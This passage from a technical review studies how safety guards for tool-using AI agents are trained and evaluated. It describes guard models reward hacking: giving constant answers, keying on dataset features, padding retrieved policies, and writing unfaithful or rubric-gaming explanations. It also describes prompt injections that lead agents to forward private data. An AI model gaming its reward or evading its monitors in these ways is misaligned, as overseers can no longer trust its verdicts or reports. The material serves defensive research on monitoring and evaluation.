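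The trade-off was much less favourable on AgentHarm. StepGuard cut the agent's score on malicious tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of benign tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. With TS-Guard, the malicious score was slightly higher, at 5.4, and benign completion was 58.4%. With the untrained Qwen model, benign completion was 67.3%, but the malicious score was 14.0. Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the guards achieved a clearly favourable balance. They did not run the plain GRPO version on AgentHarm, so it is unclear whether balancing helped.

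One reason may be that Balance-GRPO tracks a single gap for all kinds of risk. A guard can flag sensitive tools too often and malicious users too rarely, and the two biases can cancel in the average. StepGuard's errors on recorded cases suggest something like this. Many of its false alarms involved sensitive tools, while the most common type of miss was a failure to recognise malicious intent (53 of 268). In one miss, the agent submitted academic work under another person's identity, and the guard found no injection, leak or damage to a system. A designer could compute a separate gap for each source of risk, but with 64 inputs per batch, some sources would barely appear.

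The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard that checks calls against formal rules instead of learning from examples. On one benchmark, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when it explained each refusal and 68.9% when it only refused. Only the second drop was statistically significant. In Zheng and colleagues' live tests, StepGuard also gave the agent feedback with a request to reconsider, much as TS-Flow does.

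Task completion can hide false alarms when the agent is weak. *MirrorGuard* (2026) corrects the reasoning of agents that operate a computer screen. The agents in its tests complete so few tasks that a drop in the success rate would mostly be noise, so the paper instead counts how many benign tasks a defence wrongly interrupts.

At least on AgentDojo, a defence can stop most attacks without a large loss of utility. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed results for the benchmark's built-in defences on 76 tasks. An injection classifier cut attack success from 45.7% to 7.9%, but utility on attack-free tasks fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. A filter that chose the relevant tools before the run began cut attack success to 6.5%, with utility at 69.7%. If the user asked for a summary of an inbox, such a filter could remove the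 forwarding tool. It would help less if the user had asked the agent to forward something, because the agent would need that tool and an injection could misuse it.

### Unequal penalties in the reward

The most direct way to treat one error as worse than the other is to penalise it more. *SA-DRL* (2026) does this for a ransomware detector, which is not a language model, with −2.0 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm. If a right answer earns 1, a miss scores 3 points below a right answer and a false alarm scores 1.5 below. The incentive to avoid a miss is therefore only twice as strong, although the penalty is four times as large, and this matches the paper's own estimate.

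For a guard trained with GRPO on the verdict alone, such penalties have no effect. All rollouts in a group answer the same input, so their wrong verdicts are all the same kind of error. Normalisation then cancels the size of the penalty, just as it cancels a component's weight. Penalising a missed theft by 2 or by 200 gives the same training signal. With several components, a larger penalty for misses makes the verdict count for more relative to the other answers on unsafe inputs. That could break the ties in TS-Guard's reward, but it does not make unsafe inputs count more than safe ones.

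Either the weight has to enter after normalisation, as in Balance-GRPO, or the algorithm has to avoid dividing by each group's own standard deviation. *MedGuardBench* (2026), which trains a guard to check medication advice against a patient's profile, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Its reward combines the verdict, the risk categories and several penalties, and the batch-wide division keeps penalties of different sizes different. GRPO gave the highest recall on unsafe cases, while another training method gave the highest accuracy. This is consistent with a shift towards catching more unsafe cases while making more errors of other kinds, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

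A designer who uses fixed weights must know how harmful missed attacks and false alarms are, and how common unsafe actions will be in deployment. Even then, the weights do not directly determine the error rates, and the overshoot in StepGuard's comparison shows how far off reasonable-looking weights can be.

### A limit on false alarms

An operator may find it easier to state a limit than a penalty, for example that the guard should flag no more than 5% of safe actions. Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, maximises helpfulness while keeping estimated harm below a limit. It enforces the limit by adjusting a multiplier during training.

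For a guard, the goal would be to minimise misses $m$ subject to $f \leq \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. Training gives unsafe inputs a weight of 1 and safe inputs a weight of $\mu$, which it updates after each batch with a step size $\eta$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(f - \alpha)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, a batch with 25% false alarms raises $\mu$ by 0.2. The multiplier keeps rising until false alarms fall to the limit, then stays there, but Balance-GRPO's correction shrinks as the gap shrinks. The accumulated multiplier should therefore be better at removing a persistent bias.

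The method needs a reliable estimate of $f$, which a single batch does not provide. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 32 safe inputs whose rollouts mostly agree has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the trainer would have to average over many batches. If the guard cannot meet the limit while still catching attacks, $\mu$ will keep growing until the guard flags almost nothing. The limit also applies only to data like the training set, so a guard that meets it on synthetic trajectories could exceed it in a company whose agents make payments all day. As with penalties, the trainer must apply the multiplier after GRPO's normalisation. None of the agent guards discussed so far uses such a constraint.

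### A threshold set after training

It is also possible to leave training alone and change how much evidence the guard needs before it raises an alarm. When a guard writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to "unsafe", and a program can compare that number with a threshold. If the number is an accurate probability $p$ that the action is unsafe, flagging costs less on average when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

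If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. An operator could set a lower threshold for payments than for reading files, and change either one without retraining the guard model.

It is difficult to get an accurate probability from a guard that reasons first, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict before the guard gives it. Once a guard has written that the forwarding follows an instruction found in an email, it will probably give "unsafe" a probability near 1, however doubtful the case was. Moving the threshold then changes few verdicts. The operator could sample several complete answers and count the "unsafe" verdicts, but this multiplies the compute needed for each check.

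Training on balanced data also inflates the scores. If a score of 0.9 is accurate when half of all actions are unsafe, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 8% when 1% are unsafe. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how common unsafe actions are in use, and ideally some labelled cases from the operator's own system. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, changing the threshold trades misses for false alarms without making the guard better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

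An operator can treat TS-Guard's "controversial" rating as either safe or unsafe, which gives a crude threshold with two positions. For guards with three ratings, Zheng and colleagues tried both settings and reported the better result. This slightly favours those guards because they chose the setting using the test answers.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) shows that better instructions can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. Its guard decides whether a conversation turn fits an agent's purpose. Over 2,000 turns, a refined list of allowed requests gave the guard information it had lacked and reduced wrong approvals from 249 to 47, while wrong blocks went from 37 to 36. Adding a list of forbidden requests mostly made the guard stricter, reducing wrong approvals to 20 but raising wrong blocks to 82. On this mix of turns, the forbidden list is worth adding only if a wrong approval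 does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a wrong block.

### Learning from what happens after the guard intervenes

All these methods take the labels as given and change how much each error counts. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a guard called ReGuard on outcomes instead. It learns to detect danger and replace dangerous actions with better ones, using ideas from the control of vehicles and robots.

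The designer first defines a failure margin $\ell(s)$, which says how far a state of the world $s$ is from failure. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart. A negative margin means failure. The guard then learns a value $Q(z, a)$, an estimate of how close to failure the run will come if the agent takes action $a$ and the guard does its best to keep things safe afterwards. Here $z$ is the text describing the situation. Training fits the equation

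$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the state and text after the action, and $\gamma$, set to 0.99, controls how far ahead the guard looks. The minimum keeps the worst point of the run, so a safe ending cannot make up for a crash along the way.

The guard uses the same function, $Q$, both to raise an alarm and to choose a correction. If $Q$ is positive for the agent's proposed action, the guard lets it through. Otherwise, the guard replaces it with the action that has the highest $Q$.

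One of the shopping runs shows why looking ahead matters. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove five items before checkout. An unguarded Llama model removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and then one costing $14.47. That third removal lowered the total, so a guard that looks only at the next state would not flag it. But it also raised the lowest total the agent could still reach from $31.46 to $50.99, which made failure certain. The agent checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard and GPT-4o, starting from the same cart, both ended at $40.94.

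The main test was a simulated car that moves at constant speed and receives steering choices as text. The table shows how often each model steered it safely to the goal (in per cent):

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard (1 billion parameters) | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Same base model, rewarded by a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
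| Controller with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2 | 13.2 |

ReGuard came fairly close to the controller with exact knowledge. The GPT-5 result is weak evidence about current general models, since GPT-5 is from 2025 and ran with minimal reasoning. The second row is a more useful comparison because it shows how much performance the guard loses when another model's assessment replaces the actual outcome.

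As an alarm, ReGuard leaned heavily towards under-defence. It wrongly rejected only 1% of actions after which the best possible recovery could still have kept the car safe, but it detected only 56% of actions after which its own recovery would fail. Pandya and colleagues attribute the missed failures to overconfidence in the fallback.

Learning failure detection and recovery together appears to matter. One baseline used a version of Llama Guard, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure, as an alarm for three driving agents. When the alarm made the car stop, this baseline had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, and no more cars reached the goal than without it. Another baseline paired the same alarm with a separately trained recovery model that reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. Success still did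 not improve much, because the alarm came too late for any steering to help. A single version of ReGuard, trained with the smallest of the three agents' models, had the highest success rate with all three agents.

Evidence outside driving is more limited. In the shopping test, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for its base model and seven for GPT-4o. In another test, it gave spoken-style advice to a language model playing a human driver. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but the guard intervened at 62% of the steps. Because the guard's prompt included the correct steering choice, this test measured how persuasive it was more than how well it judged danger.

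The approach needs a simulator that can carry out each action and measure the result. Distances and cart totals are easy to compute, but there is no obvious way to measure how close an agent is to leaking a bank statement. Training is also slow, taking 66 to 150 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 1 billion parameters. The guard learns one fixed definition of failure, so a new rule would require retraining, whereas a guard that reads policies could in principle follow the rule immediately.

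For tool-using agents, a benchmark such as AgentDojo could serve as a partial simulator, because it already checks whether the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's. A reward based on both checks would penalise the guard when a false alarm stops the user's task or a missed attack lets the attacker's task succeed. Unequal penalties for these two errors would still affect training after GRPO normalises the rewards, since different rollouts of the same task could fail in different ways. But each run would give only one or two outcomes for several guard verdicts, so it would be hard to tell which verdict caused a failure. AgentDojo could also no longer serve as an independent test of the guard.

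## How a guard can earn reward without judging well

A reward measures judgement only through things a program can check, such as a label, a format or a match with a reference. Training favours whatever raises the number, so a guard's reward can go up while its judgement gets no better. Researchers call this reward hacking, although it requires no intention on the model's part. The evidence for the main routes varies:

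| Route to reward | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Giving the most common answer whatever the input | Observed in other models, possible in principle for guards |
| Recognising the kind of training data instead of the risk | Probably observed in a guard for user queries |
| Retrieving extra policies so that one of them is right | Retrieval grew in an agent guard, for reasons that are unclear |
| Reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons | Observed in other models |
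| Writing an explanation that satisfies an automatic scorer | Observed in a guard for user queries |
| Meeting the criteria of a rubric only superficially | Observed in other models |

### Answers that ignore the input

TS-Guard's training data contain 843 safe, 706 controversial and 644 unsafe steps, so a guard that rated every step safe would get 38% of the verdicts right. TS-Guard also earns reward for judging whether the request is malicious and whether the action is linked to an attack. If every user request in the ASB part counts as harmless, only 550 of the 2,193 steps come from malicious requests and 800 are linked to attacks. A guard that always answered "no" would then be right 75% of the time on the request and 64% on the attack.

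The table shows the average reward for such a guard and for one that gets both subtasks right but still rates everything safe. The gated version multiplies the verdict score by $(1 + \text{request} + \text{link})/3$.

| Guard's answers | Verdict reward only | Equal-weight sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no, no, safe" | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Both subtasks right, always "safe" | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
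| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither of the first two guards would stop any unsafe action, yet the extra reward components raise their rewards to 0.59 and 0.79. A gate removes this increase by giving a guard no reward for its other answers when it calls an unsafe step safe.

A high reward for constant answers does not by itself teach a guard to give them. GRPO compares rollouts for the same step, so if all 16 answer "no, no, safe", the guard learns nothing from that step. A guard is more likely to learn a constant answer to a question it cannot yet answer. Suppose it cannot tell malicious requests from honest ones and its rollouts answer yes or no at random. Training pushes it towards "no" on 75% of the steps and equally hard towards "yes" on the other 25%, so it drifts towards "no". TS-Guard did not end up giving constant answers, since it flagged 89% of the unsafe AgentDojo steps and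 only 7% of the safe ones.

The more practical problem is that a combined reward is hard to interpret. For example, RePolicy's validation reward quickly passed about 0.91, the final level of the variant without policy selection. But RePolicy also gets credit for its format and its choice of policy, which it learned early. A guard that has perfect format and retrieves the reference policy 98% of the time reaches 0.91 with only 86% of its verdicts right, below the variant's final 87.8%. The reward curve alone therefore doesn't establish that RePolicy learned faster. It probably did, since *RePolicy* also reports that the full method caught up with the variant's final test scores within 10 to 180 steps.

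Tracking each component separately solves most of this problem with almost no extra work. The designer should also show the score that a constant answer would earn on each component, and split verdict errors into missed attacks and false alarms. *RePolicy* splits its validation errors this way, and notes that a rise in reward during training did not always mean that both kinds of error had fallen.

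Models trained without ground-truth labels have collapsed into giving constant answers. Joarder and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for giving the same answer as its other rollouts. Accuracy on a set of school-level problems fell from 71.8% at step 120 to zero at step 140, by which time the model was writing long texts that mostly ended in one dominant answer. Rewarding confidence alone also failed, but in that case the answers shrank from about 990 tokens to 100-token templates. Using both rewards only delayed the collapse, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Each result comes from a single run.

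Each reward thus prevented the other's failures for a while. A guard trained on correct labels is better protected, because agreeing on a wrong verdict earns no reward. The result matters more for continuing to train a guard on unlabelled data from live agents, where agreement and confidence might be the only rewards available.

### Recognising the data instead of the risk

A guard can also give varied answers but base them on the wrong feature of the input, such as the tool descriptions that reveal many of the attacks in ASB. This probably happened to the guard for user queries in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. When the harmless examples for reinforcement learning resembled those for SFT, the guard earned nearly the maximum reward in training but became worse at recognising harmless inputs in the test.

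The training data make such a shortcut plausible because they combine dozens of public datasets, most of which supply only one class. For example, mathematics problems and trivia questions are harmless, while jailbreak prompts are harmful. A guard could therefore earn reward by recognising a familiar kind of text, which would not help it judge an unfamiliar harmless request. The paper does not test this explanation directly, and ordinary overfitting could produce the same result.

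Its remedy is to include in the reinforcement learning data several harmless datasets that the guard did not see during SFT. The designer of an agent guard could do the same with unseen tools and environments. The designer should also keep some sources out of both stages for testing, because new sources can't serve as a test once the guard has trained on them.

### Retrieving more policies than necessary

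RePolicy earns its policy reward if the reference policy is among the up to five policies it retrieves, so retrieving extra policies does not lower the reward. During reinforcement learning, the average number retrieved rose from about 1.9 to 3.2.

Five random choices from ten candidates, the smallest list that *RePolicy* tested, would include the reference policy 50% of the time, and a single choice would include it 10% of the time. For the average training list of 28.9 candidates, the figures are 17% and 3.5%. RePolicy does far better than chance, but part of its improvement during training could come from hedging by retrieving more policies. The share of trajectories where it missed the reference policy fell from 5.6% to 1.5%. If the missing policy was usually its next choice, retrieving one more would explain most of that drop without any improvement in its ranking.

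*RePolicy* interprets the increase more favourably, because the guard still selected decoys less than 1% of the time. Extra policies may also improve the verdict. In the leaked-credentials example, a policy on file operations could supplement the one on external messages.

Besides about nine decoys, each list contains one reference policy and about 19 real policies that the dataset assigns to unrelated operations. The guard almost never picks decoys, so nearly all the extra policies it picks must come from those 19. The average number of extra policies rose from about 1 to 2.2 per trajectory, and the reference policy's share of all retrieved policies fell from about 50% to 31%. Some of the extra policies may still apply, because the dataset allows only one reference policy per trajectory.

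A charge for each extra policy would help to separate the two explanations. With $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ as the set of retrieved policies, $p^*$ as the reference policy and $c$ as the charge, the policy reward would become

$$R_{\text{pol}} = \mathbf{1}[p^* \in \hat{\mathcal{P}}] - c\,(|\hat{\mathcal{P}}| - 1).$$

If the guard then retrieved fewer policies and its verdicts stayed as good, the policies it dropped were mostly padding. If its verdicts got worse, at least some of those policies were useful.

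GRPO complicates this test because, as with other weights and penalties, it cancels the size of the penalty when rollouts differ only in that penalty. Even a tiny penalty could therefore push a guard that is usually right towards a single policy, although a second one sometimes matters. The trainer would again have to apply the penalty after normalisation.

A reward that depends on the order of the guard's list avoids the need to choose a penalty for extra policies. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models to compare two answers, scores a model's list of reasons by average precision, which is higher when the correct reasons come first. If only one policy were correct, the guard would earn 1 for listing it first, 1/2 for listing it second and 1/3 for listing it third. The guard could still add policies after the correct one without losing reward, but it could no longer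 earn full reward just by including the correct policy somewhere in its list.

Another test needs no new training. The evaluator could let the guard select policies as usual but give it only the text of the reference policy. If almost all the verdicts stayed the same, the other policies probably contributed little.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

None of the four agent guards earns reward for its written reasoning. A subtask reward can catch a guard that wrongly blames the user, but not one that invents an email or cites a nonexistent policy clause.

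The closest evidence comes from judge models, which compare two answers to a question, explain which is better and give a verdict. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on the verdict alone. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* finds that this does not reliably bring a judge's reasons into line with human ones, and that a judge can pick the right answer through faulty logic. The paper therefore multiplies the reward for the verdict by the score for the reasons. *R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter gate, in which a second model checks the reasoning:

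$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and the second model approves the reasoning} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Like extra reward components, this gate gives GRPO something to learn from when all the verdicts are right. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea without a reference explanation. It checks whether each explanation is valid and supports its verdict, then trains the judge to prefer the better of two explanations that lead to the same correct verdict. The share of comparisons that the judge got right in both answer orders rose by up to 14.8 points. A judge that favours the first answer can earn reward whenever that answer is better, so this rise is direct evidence that training the reasoning can weaken a shortcut in the verdict.

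With such a gate, a mistake by the second model is as harmful as a wrong label. If the second model rejects one of eight sound answers, the rejected rollout gets an advantage of −2.65.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) finds that training small models using GRPO with a reward only for the final answer made them write more reasoning steps that the given information did not support. Its own method, which also rewards faithful steps, improved on GRPO by a wider margin when the questions were designed to mislead. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the relative improvement was 271% larger on those questions. Unsupported reasoning in a guard can therefore do little visible harm on ordinary tests but more when an attacker tries to mislead it.

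*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It compared GRPO with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In models with 14 billion parameters, GRPO's reasoning scored 29.9% higher when a language model judged it and 56.4% higher on a test of whether the reasoning logically supported the conclusion. The advantage appeared only in larger models. GRPO used several rewards in this study, including ones for structure and numerical validity, so the result does not show that rewarding only the answer is harmless.

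*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on the steps they had written. The figures below are in per cent, and a higher figure means more dependence:

| Model | Sentiment task | Mathematics task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, general-purpose | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1-32B, trained by reinforcement learning to reason | 40 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 9 |
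| o4-mini, trained by reinforcement learning to reason | 88 | 88 |

These models differ in much more than their training, and results for Grok and Gemini contradict the pattern. The paper also found that the models that relied most on their reasoning were more easily swayed by a user's opinion. This could be a problem for guards, because operators want the reasoning to determine the verdict, and a prompt injection that influences the reasoning would then influence the verdict too.

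The best available evidence for agent guards comes from Safiron's explanations, which earned no reward. When Safiron named the risk correctly, its explanations were about as accurate after GRPO as before, so there is no sign that reinforcement learning seriously damaged them. But a correct explanation may not be the one that led to the verdict, and Safiron was also trained with SFT on complete answers before GRPO.

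### Changing the evidence to test the verdict

An evaluator can check what a verdict depends on by changing the input and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess at the answer, which was correct 75% of the time. A model could earn much of the reward by copying the guess without mentioning it. The researchers then put wrong guesses into new problems and measured how often the model's answer changed.

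For a guard, each test case should change only what is needed to expose a particular shortcut. The inbox run could have these versions:

| Version of the inbox run | Right verdict | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Original: the agent follows the planted line and forwards the statement | Unsafe | Approving any well-formed call |
| The planted line remains, but the agent writes the summary | Safe | Flagging every run that contains an injection |
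| The user asks for the statement to go to that address, and there is no planted line | Safe | Treating the forwarding tool as dangerous |
| The planted line has different wording, and the agent follows it | Unsafe | Looking for familiar phrases |

The score should count a case only if the guard judges every version correctly. A guard that flags everything would judge half of the versions correctly but would get no case fully right. StepGuard's training data already contain versions like the first three, so a fair test of StepGuard would need new scenarios from a different source.

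Designers could use the same rule in training, rewarding a verdict only when the guard also gets a matching case right. A guard that always gives the same answer would then receive no reward. GRPO would need changes because it normally compares rollouts for a single input. No published experiment covered here has tested this with an agent guard.

A guard that passes these tests bases its verdict on the right evidence, but it could still write its explanation after deciding. *Drop the Act* (2026) looks for this by interrupting a model's reasoning at successive points and forcing it to answer. Once the model can give the correct answer, any later steps are labeled as written after the decision. These labels are used to train a probe, a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations. During GRPO, rollouts in which the probe detects too much of this reasoning receive zero reward.

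The same interruption could show whether a guard settles on "unsafe" before mentioning the planted line. That would be a warning sign, not proof of bad judgement, since a guard may recognise an obvious theft immediately and explain it accurately afterwards. An evaluator could also change TS-Guard's answer about the attack from yes to no before TS-Guard gives its rating. If the rating never changed, the answer would have had no influence on it.

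### Explanations scored by another model

Rewarding explanations directly creates new opportunities for unearned reward. The keyword reward that *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* abandoned is one example, since it gave high scores to explanations that contradicted their labels. The language model that replaced it makes three checks:

1. The answer contains exactly one valid label.
2. The label matches the ground truth.
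3. The explanation is consistent with the guard's label and with the reference explanation.

The guard earns reward only if it passes all three checks. This prevents the contradiction, but the paper's main test also uses a language model to judge whether explanations are consistent. If the two judges miss the same errors, an explanation that wrongly passes one will probably pass the other.

A similarity score takes less compute. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) uses one in GRPO to compare whole explanations with a reference, much as ProGuard compares category names. The score can recognise a paraphrase that a keyword count would miss. But it can also rate two sentences as similar because they share a topic, even when their meanings are opposite, as with "the user approved this transfer" and "the user never approved this transfer". A guard could therefore earn partial credit for an explanation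 that covers the right topic but gets a decisive fact wrong.

Even a perfect judge could not tell from the text whether the explanation caused the verdict. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that outside judges reward explanations that sound plausible, because the real basis for a decision is inside the model. This is a reason to supplement or replace a model-scored reward with tests that change the evidence.

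### What happens when a rubric becomes the reward

A more detailed alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. For the theft, a rubric might require the guard to name the planted instruction, identify the private data and state that the user did not authorise the transfer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied such rewards in models that answer medical and science questions.

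They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then counted how many of these a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected. The table gives that share in per cent:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
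| Weak | Rose from 39 to 65 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Strong | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

The starting values probably overstate the exploitation, because a judge that makes random errors will mistakenly credit some criteria it hadn't credited before at every check, even if the model hasn't changed. The increases under the weak judge are better evidence, and they also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept improving.

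Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. These percentages use a different denominator, but they still suggest that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy on answers from a model trained to satisfy it.

The judge made three kinds of error. In 36% of cases, it credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often. A judge might make the first kind of error by crediting a guard's explanation that names the planted instruction but misses that the agent followed it.

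Even with the strong judge, other models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the model's answers from before training. Its answers after training were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded things that an answer should include. A guard rubric would also need criteria that penalize false statements. Otherwise, a guard could earn full marks by mentioning every possible risk.

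The designer can watch for these problems by regularly scoring the guard with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps on examples unlike those in training. It looks for a widening gap between the two judges' scores, since a judge that is always slightly generous would only produce a constant gap. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead plants known biases in a judge to identify when a model starts to exploit them. A designer could do the same with a judge of guard explanations, for example by making it favour any answer that mentions a policy number.

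Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not require a second judge. They sampled answers while the model could see the rubric, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without it. During training, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. Under the weak judge, it peaked midway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end. It is unknown whether the measure would work for a guard, whose answers are short and mostly determined by the verdict.

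People still need to read some explanations, since even a panel of strong models can all make the same mistake. They should read explanations from late in training, when exploitation is most likely, and from scenarios that weren't used to choose the data or the final version of the guard. If they find no false explanations in 100 randomly chosen correct verdicts, the actual rate of false explanations could still be about 3%. More than one person should read each explanation, because human graders also disagree. The panel's agreement with human graders, measured by an F1 score averaged over the two possible marks, was 79% to 81%, similar to the agreement between people on comparable tests. An evaluator with little time could add a targeted sample of explanations that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, but should report it separately, because combining it with the random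 sample would exaggerate the error rate.

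## How much the reinforcement learning adds, and whether it transfers

RePolicy and StepGuard both went through SFT before reinforcement learning, and most of their improvement came from SFT. TS-Guard had no SFT stage, and its designers found that it did better without one. In all three cases, the effect of reinforcement learning is hard to separate from the effects of the data, the prompt and the test sets.

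### Gains at each stage

The table gives the F1 scores that *RePolicy* reports for its 4-billion-parameter model before training, after SFT and after reinforcement learning. HINTBench, the only test set here not mentioned earlier, contains agents that go wrong without any attack. The last column shows the F1 a guard would score by flagging everything, calculated for this report from the number of safe and unsafe trajectories in each set.

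| Test set | Untrained | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 75.79 | 97.71 | 99.40 | 66.7 |
| R-Judge | 63.12 | 77.61 | 82.17 | 72.2 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 11.48 | 72.20 | 62.79 | 79.1 |
| ASSEBench | 61.72 | 82.81 | 88.11 | 70.6 |
| HINTBench | 84.58 | 94.10 | 97.23 | 90.2 |
| AgentHazard | 54.11 | 97.25 | 99.20 | 100 |
| Mean | 58.47 | 86.95 | 88.15 | 79.8 |

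SFT raised the mean of the six scores by 28.5 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 1.2, or 4% of the total gain. That average understates the effect of reinforcement learning, which raised five of the scores by 1.7 to 5.3 points and lowered the sixth by 9.4. On the 500 validation examples, reinforcement learning raised the guard's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.8%, removing about a third of the errors that remained after SFT. False alarms fell from 7.4% to 3.0% of all examples, and misses fell from 8.4% to 6.8%.

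The drop on OpenAgentSafety is probably not due to one unlucky training run, because the versions of RePolicy trained without policy selection and without shuffled lists also scored well below the SFT guard there, at 58.39 and 61.46 respectively. Reinforcement learning may have made the guard flag fewer trajectories as unsafe, which would lower F1 on this set, where 189 of the 289 trajectories are unsafe. This can't be confirmed because the paper doesn't report misses and false alarms separately for this set. But an F1 of 62.79 means that RePolicy missed at least 30% of the unsafe trajectories, however many false alarms it raised.

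For StepGuard, plain GRPO added 1.8 points of accuracy to SFT, and Balance-GRPO added another 0.7. The untrained model averaged 74.1% over the paper's five recorded test sets, and the finished guard averaged 83.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have contributed roughly a quarter of the improvement, although these averages use a slightly different mix of cases from the comparison between training stages.

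The gain was larger on the 100 agent runs that Zheng and colleagues checked by hand, which came from a dataset unrelated to their own data engine. The counts below follow from the accuracy and F1 that they report:

| Guard | Unsafe runs caught, out of 50 | Safe runs flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard after SFT | 42 | 25 |
| StepGuard with plain GRPO | 41 | 16 |
| StepGuard with Balance-GRPO | 44 | 12 |
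| AgentDoG | 34 | 27 |
| TS-Guard | 17 | 11 |

Reinforcement learning halved the false alarms on these runs without increasing the misses. This is the best evidence that its benefit transfers to unfamiliar data, although the sample is small. The total gain of 15 points has a standard error of about 6 points, and the separate gains of 8 and 7 points could each be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce false alarms. Safiron produced roughly twice as many after this training. Four fifths of Safiron's training examples were risky, compared with half of StepGuard's.

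### The second stage also brings new data

In both RePolicy and StepGuard, the reinforcement learning stage used examples that the guard had not seen during SFT. Any improvement after this stage could therefore come partly from the additional data. Running SFT on all the examples would separate the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning, but neither paper reports this test.

The training data can matter more than the algorithm. Adding 1,000 examples of openly harmful intent raised StepGuard's average accuracy on single steps from 84.8% to 88.2%. That 3.4-point gain is larger than the 2.5 points the whole reinforcement learning stage added in the paper's main comparison, though the two gains were measured on different sets of cases.

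Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because it needs no written answers. It also took only about 6 GPU-hours for StepGuard, compared with 2 for SFT. A gain of two or three points may well be worth the compute, even if more SFT data could have produced the same gain.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT

Mou and colleagues trained versions of TS-Guard with SFT alone, with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and with reinforcement learning alone. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone generalised best to different kinds of agent runs. They show the scores only in a chart and give implementation details only for the reinforcement learning.

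They attribute this to SFT making the model's answers less varied. Its average output entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.61 after SFT, which would leave GRPO fewer differences between rollouts to learn from.

This is plausible, but the entropy figures are weak support for it. Entropy also falls when a model settles on a standard wording, which is harmless as long as its verdicts still vary. Counting how many groups of rollouts contain different rewards before and after SFT would be more informative. TS-Guard itself has much lower entropy than general-purpose models after reinforcement learning, so low entropy is not a problem in itself.

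The result does not contradict those for RePolicy and StepGuard, because neither of those papers compares its two-stage guard with one trained by reinforcement learning alone. There are also several reasons why SFT might help those guards more:

- **Output format.** TS-Guard only has to write a short analysis and three labels, which the untrained Qwen2.5 model could already do. RePolicy has to call a lookup tool before it answers. An untrained model may rarely make a valid call, and SFT teaches it how.
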